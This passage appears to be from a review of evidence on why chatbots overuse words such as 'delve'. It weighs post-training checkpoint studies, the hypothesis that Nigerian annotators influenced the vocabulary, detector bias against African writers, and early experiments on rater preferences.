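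The test is weak evidence about "delve", though. ChatGPT's abstracts differ from human ones in sentence length and structure, among other things, and Juzek and Ward acknowledge that any of these differences could have produced the result. Entropy also measures how confident the model was, not whether its prediction was correct. The effect was smaller in the newer models, too. The extra drop for ChatGPT's text was 0.182 in Llama 2, 0.075 in Llama 3 and 0.062 in Llama 3.1. ChatGPT's abstracts were already slightly more predictable than the human ones to the base version of Llama 3.1. One possible reason is that Meta's pretraining text by then included web pages that ChatGPT had written.

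### Word counts before and after tuning

In 2025 Juzek and Ward counted the words that a base model and its instruct version produced. They took 10,000 PubMed abstracts from 2020, dropped those under 40 words and split each of the remaining 9,853 in half. They gave the first halves to Llama 3.2 3B Base and Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and told each model to continue the article. After using GPT-4o to remove repeated sentences and chatty remarks, they had 2.3 million words from the base model and 2.2 million from the instruct model. A program labelled each word's part of speech and grouped its forms, so that "delve" and "delves" counted together.

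The largest proportional increase was for "nuanced", from 0.6 to 51.4 occurrences per million. The program had mistaken many other uses of "nuanced" for a verb, and those rose from 0.6 to 39. The verb "underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9, "firstly" from 2.4 to 119.2 and "reliance" from 1.2 to 40.1. Juzek and Ward then collected 32 words that earlier papers had linked to chatbots, among them "delve", "intricate", "pivotal" and "meticulous". The instruct model used 28 of them more than the base model did. Researchers had identified these words mostly from ChatGPT's output or from published papers, yet a small model from another company also came to use most of them more often after post-training.

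The percentages need more caution. A rate of 0.6 per million is one or two occurrences in 2.3 million words, so the 8,342% increase for "nuanced" would be very different if the base model had happened to write it three times instead of once. Topic words also get onto the list, such as "radar", which rose by 2,590% because several of the abstracts were about radar and the instruct model kept using the word, while the base model didn't. "Theanine", "flake", "staffing" and "interoceptive" look like similar cases. Roughly half of the twenty or so largest increases are of this kind and reflect how well each model kept to its subject.

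The instruct model's overuse of "underscore" looks more than three times as large when measured against the base model as when measured against human writing. In PubMed abstracts from 2020, "underscore", "underscores" and "underscoring" together occurred 14.6 times per million words. The base model's rate was 4.3, less than a third of the human rate, perhaps because it often failed to reach a conclusion. The instruct model used the verb 29 times as often as the base model but less than nine times as often as human authors, which is still heavy overuse.

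To address part of this problem, Juzek and Ward also compared the instruct model's output with the original second halves of the abstracts. The instruct model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and 813 of them were also significantly more common in its output than in the original text. So the base model's poor continuations can't alone explain the list. However, the comparison doesn't filter out topic words such as "radar", since only one of the 814 words failed it.

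The word list is good evidence that post-training added marker words to Llama 3.2. Juzek and Ward name preference tuning as the most plausible cause, reasoning that none of the other differences between the two models, including training on example answers, is known to cause overuse. They support this with a rating experiment, but the word counts would look the same if training on example answers had added all the marker words.

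### Models with a saved copy from every stage

Some open projects publish a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, after each stage of post-training. The OLMo and Tülu models are the most useful examples because they have separate checkpoints for SFT, DPO and the reinforcement learning that follows.

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) studied a very simple kind of overuse by giving 105 chatbots 96 prompts that each called for a one-word answer, such as naming a tree, a tool or a cheese. When asked just to pick a word, the chatbots answered "serendipity" 46% of the time. The word is uncommon, ranking 113th by frequency in ordinary text among the 122 different answers they gave, so they weren't falling back on a common word.

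Parikh then put the same request about 200 times to each checkpoint of OLMo 3.1 32B. The base model never answered "serendipity". After SFT, "serendipity" was the most common answer, at 14%. It fell to 7% after DPO and 2% after reinforcement learning. Two smaller models, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B, never gave the answer at any stage in 50 attempts each, so the result comes from one model. The pattern was broader across all 96 prompts. The table shows how often each checkpoint gave the answer most common among the 105 chatbots.

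| Model | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 23% | 54% | 58% | 57% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 25% | 37% | 43% | 42% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 5% | 22% | 19% | 18% |

SFT made by far the largest difference in all three. Part of that difference is only that SFT teaches a base model to answer questions at all, so Parikh also looked at the models' internal probabilities, which don't depend on getting a usable reply. He took about six leading answers for each prompt and checked which one each model gave the highest probability. The base models already ranked the chatbots' favourite answer first for 56% to 68% of the prompts, compared with 17% by chance. SFT didn't raise that share, but in the 32B model it raised the favourite's portion of the six answers' total probability from 44% to 58%. On this evidence, SFT mostly made the models more consistent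 in giving answers that pretraining had already made likely.

The OLMo project also publishes its training examples. "Serendipity" appears in only 395 of 2.15 million SFT examples, but in some of those an imaginary software tool returns random words, most often "serendipity". It is unknown whether those few examples had any effect, and Parikh calls the link correlational.

The census weakens Juzek and Ward's reason for setting SFT aside. In at least one model, SFT produced a favourite word before any preference tuning, and preference tuning then made the word rarer. This evidence is indirect, because picking a word on request is a different task from writing an abstract. "Serendipity" is the sort of word people offer when asked for an interesting one, whereas "delve" appears unprompted.

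The Mandarin study by Peng and colleagues is closer to the problem of prose style because it counts the "not X, but Y" construction in full answers to 1,061 prompts. It covers twelve checkpoints from five families of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The construction became more frequent after SFT in all five families. In the two families with a DPO checkpoint, it increased again after DPO, and by more than it had after SFT. The rate in Tülu 3 rose by 0.02 occurrences per 10,000 characters at SFT and by 0.15 at DPO, and the rate in OLMo 2 rose by 0.08 and then by 0.12.

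This is the best evidence from checkpoints that preference tuning adds to a stylistic habit, but the amounts are tiny and some are not robust. When Peng and colleagues excluded answers that hit the length limit, the increase at SFT in OLMo 2 became a decrease. In another family, MiMo, much of the total came from the model repeating itself. Peng and colleagues call the results descriptive and say that only controlled retraining could establish which stage is responsible.

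In the preference data used for Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, the preferred answers contained the construction 15% and 27% more often than the rejected ones, but the difference disappeared in both collections once Peng and colleagues adjusted for the answers' length and share of Chinese characters. Longer answers have more room for any construction, so a general preference for length could have produced the whole gap. The percentages also come from small counts, such as 86 preferred answers against 75 rejected ones among Tülu's 272,000 pairs.

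The larger difficulty is that these open models mostly don't have the habit that the study set out to explain. Human writers used "not X, but Y" 0.94 times per 10,000 Chinese characters. Ten of the twelve open checkpoints stayed below 0.5, including most of those that had been through SFT or DPO, while the five commercial models ranged from 2.4 to 8.7. The comparison with human writers is rough because their texts answered different prompts, but the open and commercial models answered the same prompts, and the gap between them is wide. These open training recipes therefore contain little of whatever makes commercial chatbots use the construction so often. The commercial models may be larger, may have had much more preference tuning or may have learned from other chatbots' answers in Chinese, but their developers don't publish enough to tell.

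### Base models that overuse "delve", and tuning that removes a habit

If post-training were the only source of chatbot style, base models should write like people. They do in some conditions and not in others.

Mahapatra asked 13 models for essays on 15 topics, such as the benefits and drawbacks of remote work, and compared 24 features of the essays with human text. The features included headings, bullet points, semicolons and a few phrases. Both base and instruct models departed from the human rates, and the model that overused "delve into" the most was a base model, Llama 3.1 8B. It used the phrase roughly 100 times per million tokens, which is 178 times the rate in The Pile.

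Mahapatra attributes the overuse to chatbot prompts, which call for formal, explanatory prose that contains far more headings and stock phrases than the average web page. This is the modified null hypothesis about register, and it has some support here, because the Llama 3.1 base model, which had not been trained on raters' preferences, wrote "delve into" very often when the prompt asked for an essay. But Llama 3.1's pretraining text may already have contained essays by ChatGPT, in which case the base model had picked up the effects of OpenAI's post-training. Comparing the base model with The Pile can't distinguish these explanations, because The Pile isn't the text Meta used.

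Mahapatra also concludes that post-training doesn't cause the distinctive style, because none of four base and instruct pairs differed significantly. The numbers don't support so strong a claim. Average overuse rose from base to instruct by 138% in Mistral 7B, by 174% in Llama 3.2 3B (the pair that Juzek and Ward used) and by 1,194% in OLMo 1B, and fell by 14% in Llama 3.1 8B. Because the 24 features vary so much, a large real effect could easily fail to reach significance. The averages are also a poor guide to word use, since much of the OLMo increase comes from headings, which the instruct model put into nearly every essay.

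Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, got nearly the opposite result by giving the models much longer prompts. They split texts from a corpus of contemporary British English, used the first 500 words as the prompt and compared each model's continuation with the rest of the original. Their measure combines 67 grammatical and lexical features into six dimensions, such as how narrative a text is or how explicitly it identifies what it refers to. A base model, Llama 3.1 405B, matched human style most closely. Its continuations differed from the originals about as much as the two halves of a human text differ from each other. An older base model, davinci-002, also did well, particularly on explicit reference, the dimension on which most instruct models differed most from the human texts.

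The two studies can be reconciled because how often a base model uses "delve" depends on the prompt. A base model given 500 words of a memoir continues in that style, but with a one-line request for an analysis of remote work, it has only the genre to go on and writes the kind of essay the request suggests. There is therefore no single base-model rate for "delve" to subtract from the instruct model's.

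Prompts affect instruct models too. Milička and colleagues had to tell their instruct models to continue in the same manner and style, since otherwise they tended to summarise the text or answer questions in it. The base models got no such instruction. In a side experiment with GPT-3.5 Turbo, the researchers replaced their short instruction with the long one that OpenAI used for ChatGPT. Without any further training, the model's style changed so much that it resembled GPT-4 and GPT-4o more than it resembled itself under the short instruction.

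Post-training can also remove a habit. Many readers regard the em dash as a sign of chatbot writing. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) found four em dashes in 8,186 words of essays by the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and none in 9,241 words by the instruct version. The base model's four might be a fluke, but the instruct model's zero is better supported, because two Llama instruct models produced no em dashes in about 40,000 further words. Headings, bullets and similar formatting also fell after tuning, from 28 instances to 5.

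Em dash use varied widely among other companies' models. Per 1,000 words, GPT-4.1 used 10.6 em dashes, Claude Opus 4.6 used 9.1 and the later GPT-5.4 used 1.4, while eight published human essays averaged 3.2. Freeburg attributes these differences to RLHF, but comparing a base model with a finished one also captures the effects of SFT and the rest of post-training. Parikh found a comparable contrast between two DeepSeek models that share a base. One gave the same answer all eight times for 35 of his 96 prompts, the other for only 7. So post-training doesn't automatically cause overuse of particular words. That depends on which words the developer's examples and preference data favour, and those words could differ between OpenAI and Meta.

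### How far SFT and preference tuning can be told apart

These studies can't yet show which stage adds marker words to English prose, because none of them counted "delve", "underscore" or "intricate" after each stage. Such an experiment would take little compute. It would involve giving Juzek and Ward's 9,853 half-abstracts to the OLMo base model and to its checkpoints after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, then counting the words in each model's output. Juzek and Ward name OLMo as a good candidate for further work.

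The closest evidence comes from comparing whole vocabularies. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) examined the OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 checkpoints and found that preference tuning, which came after SFT, brought the two families' answers closer together, both in meaning and in the words they shared. Preference tuning therefore seems to push different models towards a common vocabulary. But two answers that make the same point will share ordinary words, so the overlap could grow without any increase in the use of "delve".

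OLMo's later training stages differ from the process OpenAI described for InstructGPT, so even a full set of counts from OLMo would leave something out. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the preference data for the 7B instruct model include pairs judged by a GPT model, and its reinforcement learning rewards answers that a program can verify. If the 32B model was trained the same way, the drop in "serendipity" during reinforcement learning doesn't show what a reward model fitted to human choices would do.

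DPO starts from the model that SFT produced, so an increase at DPO may be partly due to the example answers used in SFT. Separating the two effects would require a model that went straight from pretraining to preference tuning. The same study includes six models that skip both SFT and DPO and go directly to reinforcement learning, but none that skips only SFT.

There is therefore good evidence that post-training as a whole is a source of the marker words, at least in Llama, though the register that chatbot prompts call for also contributes somewhat. SFT can establish a favourite word without any ranking, and preference tuning probably strengthens some habits and weakens others. Juzek and Ward's word counts fit SFT and human preferences equally well, so their case that human preferences are responsible for words like "delve" has to rest on their experiments with raters.

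## The annotator-dialect explanation and Nigerian English

If post-training made ChatGPT overuse "delve", the word may have come from the people OpenAI paid to write and judge answers. Alex Hern made this argument in his April 2024 Guardian column, which Fanatical Futurist (2024) reposted. He wrote that AI companies hire annotators in African countries because educated English speakers there will work for low pay. "Delve" is far more common in Nigerian business English than in British or American English. The annotators wrote example answers in the English they normally use, and the model learned to imitate it.

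Each step is plausible, but Hern's evidence about hiring was about content moderators in Kenya, while his claim about vocabulary was about Nigeria. The argument also changed as it spread. Willison, in *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English*, described annotators in countries like Nigeria who compare answers and vote for the best. Voting can't introduce a word, so in Willison's version "delve" must have come from somewhere else.

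Neither version explains the other words ChatGPT overuses. Hern himself mentioned a dataset in which "delve" wasn't ChatGPT's most distinctive word, and "explore", "tapestry", "testament" and "leverage" were all far more frequent in its output than on the internet. Either Nigerians favour those words too, or something else made ChatGPT overuse them and could have made it overuse "delve" as well.

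### Who the annotators were

OpenAI hasn't published who wrote or ranked the answers that trained ChatGPT. The closest evidence is an anonymous survey answered by 19 of the about 40 contractors who worked on InstructGPT, ChatGPT's predecessor. OpenAI hired them through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. The published nationality percentages are consistent with 18 people answering that question: four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans, and one person each from Albania, Brazil, Canada, Colombia, India, Uruguay and Zimbabwe. Nobody reported being Nigerian or Kenyan.

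A few of the contractors who didn't reply could have been Nigerian. A random sample of 18 from a group of 40 would miss all the Nigerians about 8% of the time if there were four of them, and less than 0.1% of the time if there were ten. The contractors chose whether to reply, so these odds are only a guide, but Nigerians are unlikely to have dominated the group. OpenAI could have hired a larger and quite different workforce for ChatGPT.

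OpenAI's hiring tests may also have limited the influence of any one dialect. Applicants ranked sample answers, and the company favoured those whose rankings matched its researchers'. Applicants also wrote answers to sensitive prompts, and OpenAI graded these answers out of seven, with six as a rough pass mark. An applicant whose phrasing struck the graders as odd was probably less likely to be hired.

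The Kenyan workers had a different job, labelling toxic text. In *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, Perrigo (2023) reported for TIME that OpenAI signed three contracts with the outsourcing firm Sama in late 2021. About three dozen people in Kenya read and labelled passages describing sexual abuse, hate speech or violence, and took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour. Workers said Sama expected them to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, but Sama said it expected 70. OpenAI used the labels for a detector of toxic text, which it later built into ChatGPT.

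Sama delivered its last batch in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Labelling a passage as violent doesn't show a model how the labeller writes or which of two polite answers she would prefer. Perrigo doesn't describe Sama's workers writing or ranking chatbot answers. OpenAI doesn't name its outsourcing firms, so other Kenyans may have done such work, but his investigation is not evidence that they did.

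Scale AI is a more plausible link to Nigeria. A Washington Post article, which Magnificent Plan News (2023) reposted, names OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft among Scale AI's clients. According to Scale AI's *Scale and Remotasks* (2023), the company has employees and contractors around the world who support RLHF and model training. Many of its contractors worked through Remotasks, an online platform. In March 2024 the company cut off workers in Nigeria, Kenya and Pakistan, according to a Rest of World investigation that Gold summarised for Computerworld.

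Musau (2024), in *Remotasks users unable to access popular online gig site*, lists copywriting, media labelling and AI model training as tasks on the platform, and Gold mentions laser scans from cars. Some of the copywriting or model training could have involved writing answers for a chatbot. Nigerians did data work for a company that supplied OpenAI, but none of this reporting shows them writing or ranking answers for ChatGPT.

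Filipinos have at least as strong a claim as Nigerians to have influenced ChatGPT's prose. Pixel Envy's *Behind the ‘A.I.’ Boom, an Army of Workers in ‘Digital Sweatshops’* quotes the Washington Post's estimate, from former employees, that Remotasks had at least 10,000 workers in the Philippines. Filipinos were also one of the two largest groups in OpenAI's survey. A test of whether annotators pass on their dialect should therefore look for Philippine usages in ChatGPT's prose as well as Nigerian ones.

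### How common "delve" is in Nigerian English

Even if Nigerians wrote some of ChatGPT's example answers, their dialect could explain its overuse of "delve" only if they use the word more than other people do. Juzek and Ward looked for their focal words in the International Corpus of English (ICE), which has separate collections for different countries, most of about a million words. They found no variety of English in which the words were especially common, and concluded that their initial analysis didn't support Hern. But "delve" is so rare that a million words may contain only a handful of uses, and counting "delve", "delves", "delved" and "delving" separately makes each count even smaller.

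*Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models* (Chooi, 2026) did find a difference. It compared the written part of ICE's Nigerian collection with a sample from the Corpus of Contemporary American English, counting pairs of neighbouring words that included a form containing "delve". The Nigerian text had 5 among 400,782 pairs (12.5 per million), and the American text had 22 among 7 million (3.1 per million). Nigerians thus appear to use the word about four times as often as Americans.

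At the American rate, the Nigerian text would have contained one or two such pairs. If every use were independent, five or more would appear by chance only about 1% of the time. But a single writer who likes the word may use it several times, and a mid-sentence "delve" belongs to two pairs, so five pairs could come from as few as three uses. Chooi considers the numbers too small for a strong conclusion and warns that the two collections may differ in subject matter as well as dialect.

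A larger corpus, the Corpus of Global Web-Based English (GloWbE), could settle the matter. It contains about 1.9 billion words from 20 countries, including Nigeria, and is about 100 times the size of ICE, according to *Corpora and AI / LLMs*, a page on the website that hosts it. In that page's comparison, a word had to appear at least 60 times in a country, in at least 20 different texts, to count as typical of that country, as "tribalistic" did for Nigeria. Chooi's evidence for "delve" falls far short of that standard. If Nigerian pages made up 1% of GloWbE, a rate of 12.5 per million would yield more than 200 uses, enough to check the fourfold difference. Neither Chooi nor Juzek and Ward report a count from GloWbE.

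Even if the fourfold difference is real, it is much too small to explain ChatGPT's habit by imitation alone. In the abstracts that Juzek and Ward generated with ChatGPT-3.5, "delve", "delves" and "delved" occur a total of 209 times per million words, about 17 times the Nigerian rate. The genre doesn't explain this gap, since human-written PubMed abstracts from 2020 contain these three forms less than once per million words. A model that copied Nigerian writers perfectly would use "delve" somewhat more than an American does, and most readers wouldn't notice.

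The example answers for InstructGPT were also short. Based on the average lengths OpenAI published, the whole training set had about 555,000 tokens, or roughly 400,000 words, the same size as Chooi's Nigerian corpus. If Nigerians had written all of it and used "delve" as often as in that corpus, the word would have appeared about five times. OpenAI may have used far more example answers for ChatGPT, and a model can pick up a general register from many small cues without seeing a particular word often. But some later stage would still have had to amplify the word heavily. Annotators' dialect could have made the model slightly more likely to use "delve" at first, but it can't account for most of the overuse.

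In *Delving Into Reader's Digest*, the Nigerian linguist and writer Kọ́lá Túbọ̀sún remembers his father's collection of the magazine and its vocabulary puzzle, "It Pays to Increase Your Word Power". He suspects that the magazine taught a generation of readers to write "delve" for "dive", "exorbitant" for "expensive", "interim" for "temporary" and "panacea" for "solution", though he calls this conjecture. If ChatGPT picked up "delve" from Nigerian annotators, it should have picked up other formal usages from them too, and the last three words are candidates. None of the three is among Juzek and Ward's 21 focal words, but this is only mild evidence against the explanation, because biomedical abstracts rarely need a word like "exorbitant".

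Túbọ̀sún also points out that developers train language models on magazines, novels and textbooks. Nigerians and chatbots could therefore have learned "delve" from the same kind of formal writing, without annotators passing it on. That would explain why the styles resemble each other, but not why post-training makes marker words more frequent.

### Llama before and after Remotasks left Nigeria

The best test of the explanation would be to train copies of one base model on the same example answers, then have annotators from a different country carry out the rest of each copy's training. Chooi looked for a natural experiment close to this. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, while Nigerians could still work on Remotasks, and Llama 3.1 in July 2024, more than four months after they lost access. If Nigerian annotators had influenced Llama 2, post-training should have moved its prose towards Nigerian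 English, but not Llama 3.1's. Chooi left out Llama 3, released in April 2024, because Nigerians might have worked on it before they lost access.

Chooi gave the base and instruct versions of each model the questions from two standard test sets, AlpacaEval and MT-Bench. The answers contained between 220,000 and 260,000 word pairs per model. A pair is any two neighbouring words, so "it is not" contains "it is" and "is not". Chooi then compared how often each pair occurred in the models' answers and in the Nigerian and American collections. Pairs capture some grammar and phrasing that counts of single words miss.

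The measure of difference was the Jensen–Shannon distance. Let *P* be the share of each pair in one text, *Q* its share in the other, and *M* the average of the two. The distance is

√( ½ Σ *P* log₂(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log₂(*Q*/*M*) ),

where each sum runs over all the pairs. The result is 0 for texts with identical shares and 1 for texts with no pairs in common. Imagine two texts made up of only two pairs, "it is" and "it's a". If the shares are 80% and 20% in one text and 40% and 60% in the other, the distance is 0.35. Real texts contain a great many rare pairs that reflect their topics, so distances between them are much larger. The Nigerian and American collections are 0.66 apart.

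The table gives Chooi's distances. The last column is the distance from American text minus the distance from Nigerian text, so a higher number means the model is relatively closer to Nigerian text.

| Model | Distance from Nigerian text | Distance from US text | US minus Nigerian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, base | 0.6913 | 0.7062 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 2 13B, chat | 0.6946 | 0.7128 | 0.0182 |
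| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.6915 | 0.7064 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruct | 0.7091 | 0.7224 | 0.0133 |

The base versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 have the same gap, 0.0149, so pretraining probably doesn't explain any later difference between them. After post-training, the gap grew by 0.0033 in Llama 2 and shrank by 0.0016 in Llama 3.1. Chooi reads this as Llama 2 moving towards Nigerian English and Llama 3.1 moving away from it, which is the pattern the annotator-dialect explanation predicts.

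Both models moved away from both the Nigerian and American collections, whereas a model picking up Nigerian English would be expected to move closer to Nigerian text. Llama 2's distance rose by 0.0033 from Nigerian text and 0.0066 from American text, so its gap grew only because it moved further from the American collection. Llama 3.1 moved much further from both, by 0.0176 from Nigerian text and 0.0160 from American text.

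Another problem is that both base models were closer to the Nigerian collection than to the American one before any annotator had worked on them, even though, as Chooi notes, the web text used in pretraining is mostly American. That initial gap is more than four times the shift that Chooi attributes to annotators. The most likely reason for the gap is that the collections contain different kinds of writing. If the Nigerian collection has more essays and explanations and the American one more stories, any training that makes a model explain things would make it look more Nigerian.

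The base models also didn't always answer the questions. When Chooi requested a travel blog post about Hawaii, the base version of Llama 2 described what such a post should contain, while the chat version wrote one. When asked about actors who had started on Broadway, the Llama 3.1 base model repeated a paragraph about the street. These failures could easily have affected the word pairs more in one model family than in the other.

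Chooi gives no error bars, so we can't tell whether shifts of 0.0033 and 0.0016 are larger than chance would produce. Rerunning the calculation on random subsets of the prompts and human texts would show how much the gap varies. Chooi also compares only two model families, and they differ in more than their annotators. The Llama 2 model is larger, and Chooi recommends repeating the test with the 7B version. Meta may also have chosen its example answers differently, and it switched from RLHF in Llama 2 to DPO in the Llama 3 family.

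Nobody has confirmed that Nigerians worked on Llama 2. Chooi infers it from Scale AI's dominance and from Meta's later purchase of 49% of the company. Meta declined to comment to AFP on its relationship with Scale. The closure may also have been incomplete, since Remotasks's parent company told AFP that it had "reduced its footprint" in Kenya and closed accounts for rule-breaking. Even after a complete closure in March, Meta could still have trained Llama 3.1 on answers and rankings that Nigerians had produced earlier.

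The counts of "delve" itself, which cover the same forms as before, are harder to square with the explanation.

| Text | Pairs containing "delve" | Per million pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Nigerian English | 5 | 12.5 |
| US English | 22 | 3.1 |
| Llama 2 13B, base | 1 | 3.9 |
| Llama 2 13B, chat | 7 | 31.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 2 | 8.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruct | 12 | 49.2 |

Llama 3.1 Instruct used "delve" more often than Llama 2 Chat (12 times against 7), although it is supposed to be the model without Nigerian annotators. Chooi notes that the proportional increase from the base model was larger in Llama 2, about eightfold against sixfold, but doesn't rely on it, because a single extra "delve" from the Llama 2 base model would have cut the eightfold increase to fourfold. The difference between 7 and 12 could also be chance, so the counts don't show that "delve" became more common after the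 closure. But they don't show that it became rarer either, as it should have if Nigerian annotators had been keeping it frequent. Llama 3.1 could instead have picked the word up from chatbot text in its training data, in which case its frequency is weak evidence of who annotated the model.

### Contractions and the formal register

Chooi's other result concerns formality. To find the word pairs behind the shift, Chooi scored each one by multiplying two differences: how much more common the pair is in Nigerian than in American text, and how much more post-training raised its share in Llama 2 than in Llama 3.1. A high score means the pair is either more common in Nigerian text and raised more in Llama 2, or more common in American text and raised more in Llama 3.1.

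The ten highest-scoring pairs on the Nigerian side include "it is", "is not", "should be" and "such as", and none contains a contraction. On the American side they include "it's a" and "it's not", along with "do you", "i was" and "and then". Chooi connects this with research on English in Nigeria, where most people learn the language at school and a formal register is a sign of education. On this account, Nigerian annotators preferred "it is" to "it's", and Llama 2 learned the same preference.

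Annotators could more plausibly have passed on a habit of avoiding contractions than the word "delve", because the choice of whether to use a contraction comes up in nearly every paragraph. The lists don't show that they did. "Of the", "by the" and "such as", also on the Nigerian side, are typical of expository prose anywhere, while "i was" and "and then" would be expected in stories and conversation. The differences between the lists may therefore come from the kind of writing rather than the country. Chooi also doesn't report how often each model used contractions overall.

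Nigerian English is not formal in every respect. In GloWbE, "like" as used in "and I was like" appears 1.34 times per million words on Nigerian pages, compared with 1.10 on Australian pages and 0.77 on New Zealand ones. People write differently on web pages than in the documents that corpus compilers collect, and an annotator following a style guide might write differently from both.

Chooi responds to the objection that younger Nigerians, who probably make up most of the annotators, do use contractions. A 2018 survey at the University of Jos found that 87% of students did. Chooi replies that nobody would conduct such a survey unless contractions carried a stigma, and that most of the students who used them said it affected their fluency. But a stigma doesn't show what people write when they are paid by the task, and the 87% figure makes it less likely that this community taught a chatbot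 to avoid contractions.

Chooi rightly points out that post-training doesn't make every model more formal, since Llama 3.1 moved towards contractions rather than away from them. But Meta may have wanted a chattier assistant in 2024 and written its guidelines accordingly, which would produce the same difference between models whatever the annotators' nationality.

Chooi suggests further comparisons that could separate these possibilities. New Zealanders probably did little of the annotation, so Llama 2 shouldn't show the same relative shift towards New Zealand English. Kenyans lost access to Remotasks and Filipinos didn't, so the difference between the two Llamas should appear for Kenyan English but not for Philippine English. If it appeared for all three varieties, formality or genre would be the better explanation. Even a clear shift towards Kenyan and Nigerian English wouldn't show whether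 annotators had written the formal phrases or only ranked them higher, or whether the reward model had a dialect bias of its own.

The annotator-dialect explanation has a plausible mechanism and a possible fourfold difference in the use of one word, but no documented link between Nigerian annotators and ChatGPT's example answers. Nigerians working for Scale AI may have written many example answers, and a published record of that work could change this assessment if it covered the years before March 2024. *Nigeria’s AI Training Workers Are Being Locked Out* (Okeke, May 2026) described Nigerians as shut out of the most valuable training platforms, so newer models are less likely to reflect their English.

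### Writers mistaken for chatbots

Nigerian and Kenyan writers can sound like ChatGPT whether or not annotators caused the resemblance. In *I'm Kenyan. I Don't Write Like ChatGPT*, the writer Marcus Olang describes spending days on a proposal that the client then asked him to rewrite with "a more human touch" because it sounded a little like ChatGPT. He concedes that the resemblance is real, since he and the chatbot both often use balanced sentences, linking phrases and semicolons.

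He traces the style to the forty-minute composition paper in the Kenya Certificate of Primary Education, an exam that helped decide which secondary school a child could attend. Teachers told pupils to open with a proverb, build each paragraph around a topic sentence and return to the proverb at the end. Pupils filled exercise books with "wow words" and wrote that characters "strode purposefully" rather than walked. Olang sees this as the English of colonial administrators and headmasters, which schools preserved after independence because it helped people get into universities and office jobs.

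Olang's essay is often similar to Hern's argument, but it gives a different cause. Olang thinks ChatGPT sounds Kenyan because developers trained it on books, academic papers and legal documents written in the same formal tradition, and he doesn't mention annotators. His account is good evidence of how one Kenyan learned to write and what a client said to him, but not of how often this happens to other writers or where ChatGPT got its style.

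Nigerians raised the same worry in the replies to Paul Graham's post about "delve". One user quoted by TheCable predicted that people who already suspected clever students of cheating would now treat "delve" and "unlock" as proof of ChatGPT use. The linguist Uju Anya compared Graham to British and American professors who punish African students for using English the professors assume they can't know.

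If Nigerians use "delve" more than Americans do, the word is weaker evidence of a chatbot in their writing, and a reader who makes no allowance for that will wrongly suspect more of them. In Chooi's data, Llama 3.1 Instruct used "delve" about 16 times as often as the American writers and about 4 times as often as the Nigerian ones. Suppose those rates are accurate, Llama is typical of chatbots, and a reader believes that a chatbot wrote one in ten of the proposals she receives. Finding "delve" in a proposal should then raise her estimate to about 64% if the sender is American, but only to about 30% if the sender is Nigerian. The counts behind these figures are very small, so the exact percentages mean little.

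Software that claims to detect chatbot text doesn't usually work from a short list of suspicious words. Olang says such tools measure perplexity, which is how hard the next word is to predict, and burstiness, which is how much sentences vary in length and structure. He argues that Kenyan schools train pupils to write predictable, even prose that a detector will flag. That may be right about sentence structure, but "ambled nonchalantly" is harder to predict than "walked", so the wow words should raise perplexity. Only testing the tools on Kenyan writing would show which effect is larger.

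Chooi cites a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues, which found that AI detectors were biased against non-native writers of English. This supports Olang's general complaint, but it doesn't establish an error rate for Kenyans or Nigerians, many of whom have used English throughout their schooling. Detectors and chatbots have also changed since 2023, so the result is a poor guide to how often detectors make such mistakes today.

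Chooi proposes that annotators' dialects may contribute to the bias. If companies train chatbots on the preferences of people in Nigeria or Kenya, a detector that learns to recognise chatbots' writing may also learn to recognise Nigerians' and Kenyans' writing. The study didn't run a detector on anyone's writing, so this remains a hypothesis. The Nigerian part of ICE would be a good test. It came out in 2014, eight years before ChatGPT, so a detector that attributes any of its texts to a chatbot is certainly wrong. If annotators' dialects contribute to the bias, the error rate should be higher for Nigerian texts than for equally formal texts from a country that supplied few annotators.

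## The rater-preference explanation and its experiments

According to the rater-preference explanation, raters slightly favour answers that contain marker words over equally good answers that don't. This could be true even if neither Nigerians nor anyone else wrote "delve" in example answers, so the weak evidence that they did doesn't count against it.

Juzek and Ward give two kinds of reason for such a preference, one of which concerns who the raters are. Raters tend to be young, and nearly all the marker words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, so raters may share the taste of their generation. In that case chatbots have sped up a change already under way in English. Raters also tend to live in the Global South, whereas most complaints about "delve" have come from the Global North, so the words may suit the raters' own English.

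The other reason is raters' working conditions, which may lead them to judge an answer by how it sounds. Juzek and Ward note that many readers take fluent writing as a sign of good content, and that AI companies often rely on raters who earn little and work under time pressure. Such a rater might treat "intricate" as evidence that the writer knows the subject, even if the answer isn't about science. Juzek and Ward doubt that research abstracts played much part in training, and think it more likely that raters' taste in academic writing in general carried over to abstracts.

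### The first experiment

Juzek and Ward first tested for the preference in 2024, with 201 people in India recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They had ChatGPT-3.5 write two versions of each of 200 short abstracts. For one version, the prompt suggested four of their 21 focal words, and a script made ChatGPT revise the text until it contained at least three. For the other version, the prompt banned all 21 focal words and 21 similar ones.

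More than half of the focal-word versions had "delve" in the first sentence. To keep participants from guessing the purpose, the researchers included such versions in only 15 of the 30 pairs they used. Each participant judged five of the 30 pairs, mixed with ten pairs in which neither version contained focal words.

After discarding careless participants and implausibly fast answers, Juzek and Ward had 607 ratings of the 30 pairs. Participants leaned slightly towards the versions without focal words, but chance could easily have produced that result (*p* = 0.174). The published coefficients imply that participants chose the focal-word version about 42% of the time in the half of the pairs where it had "delve" in the first sentence (*p* = 0.023) and about 52% of the time in the other half (*p* = 0.651).

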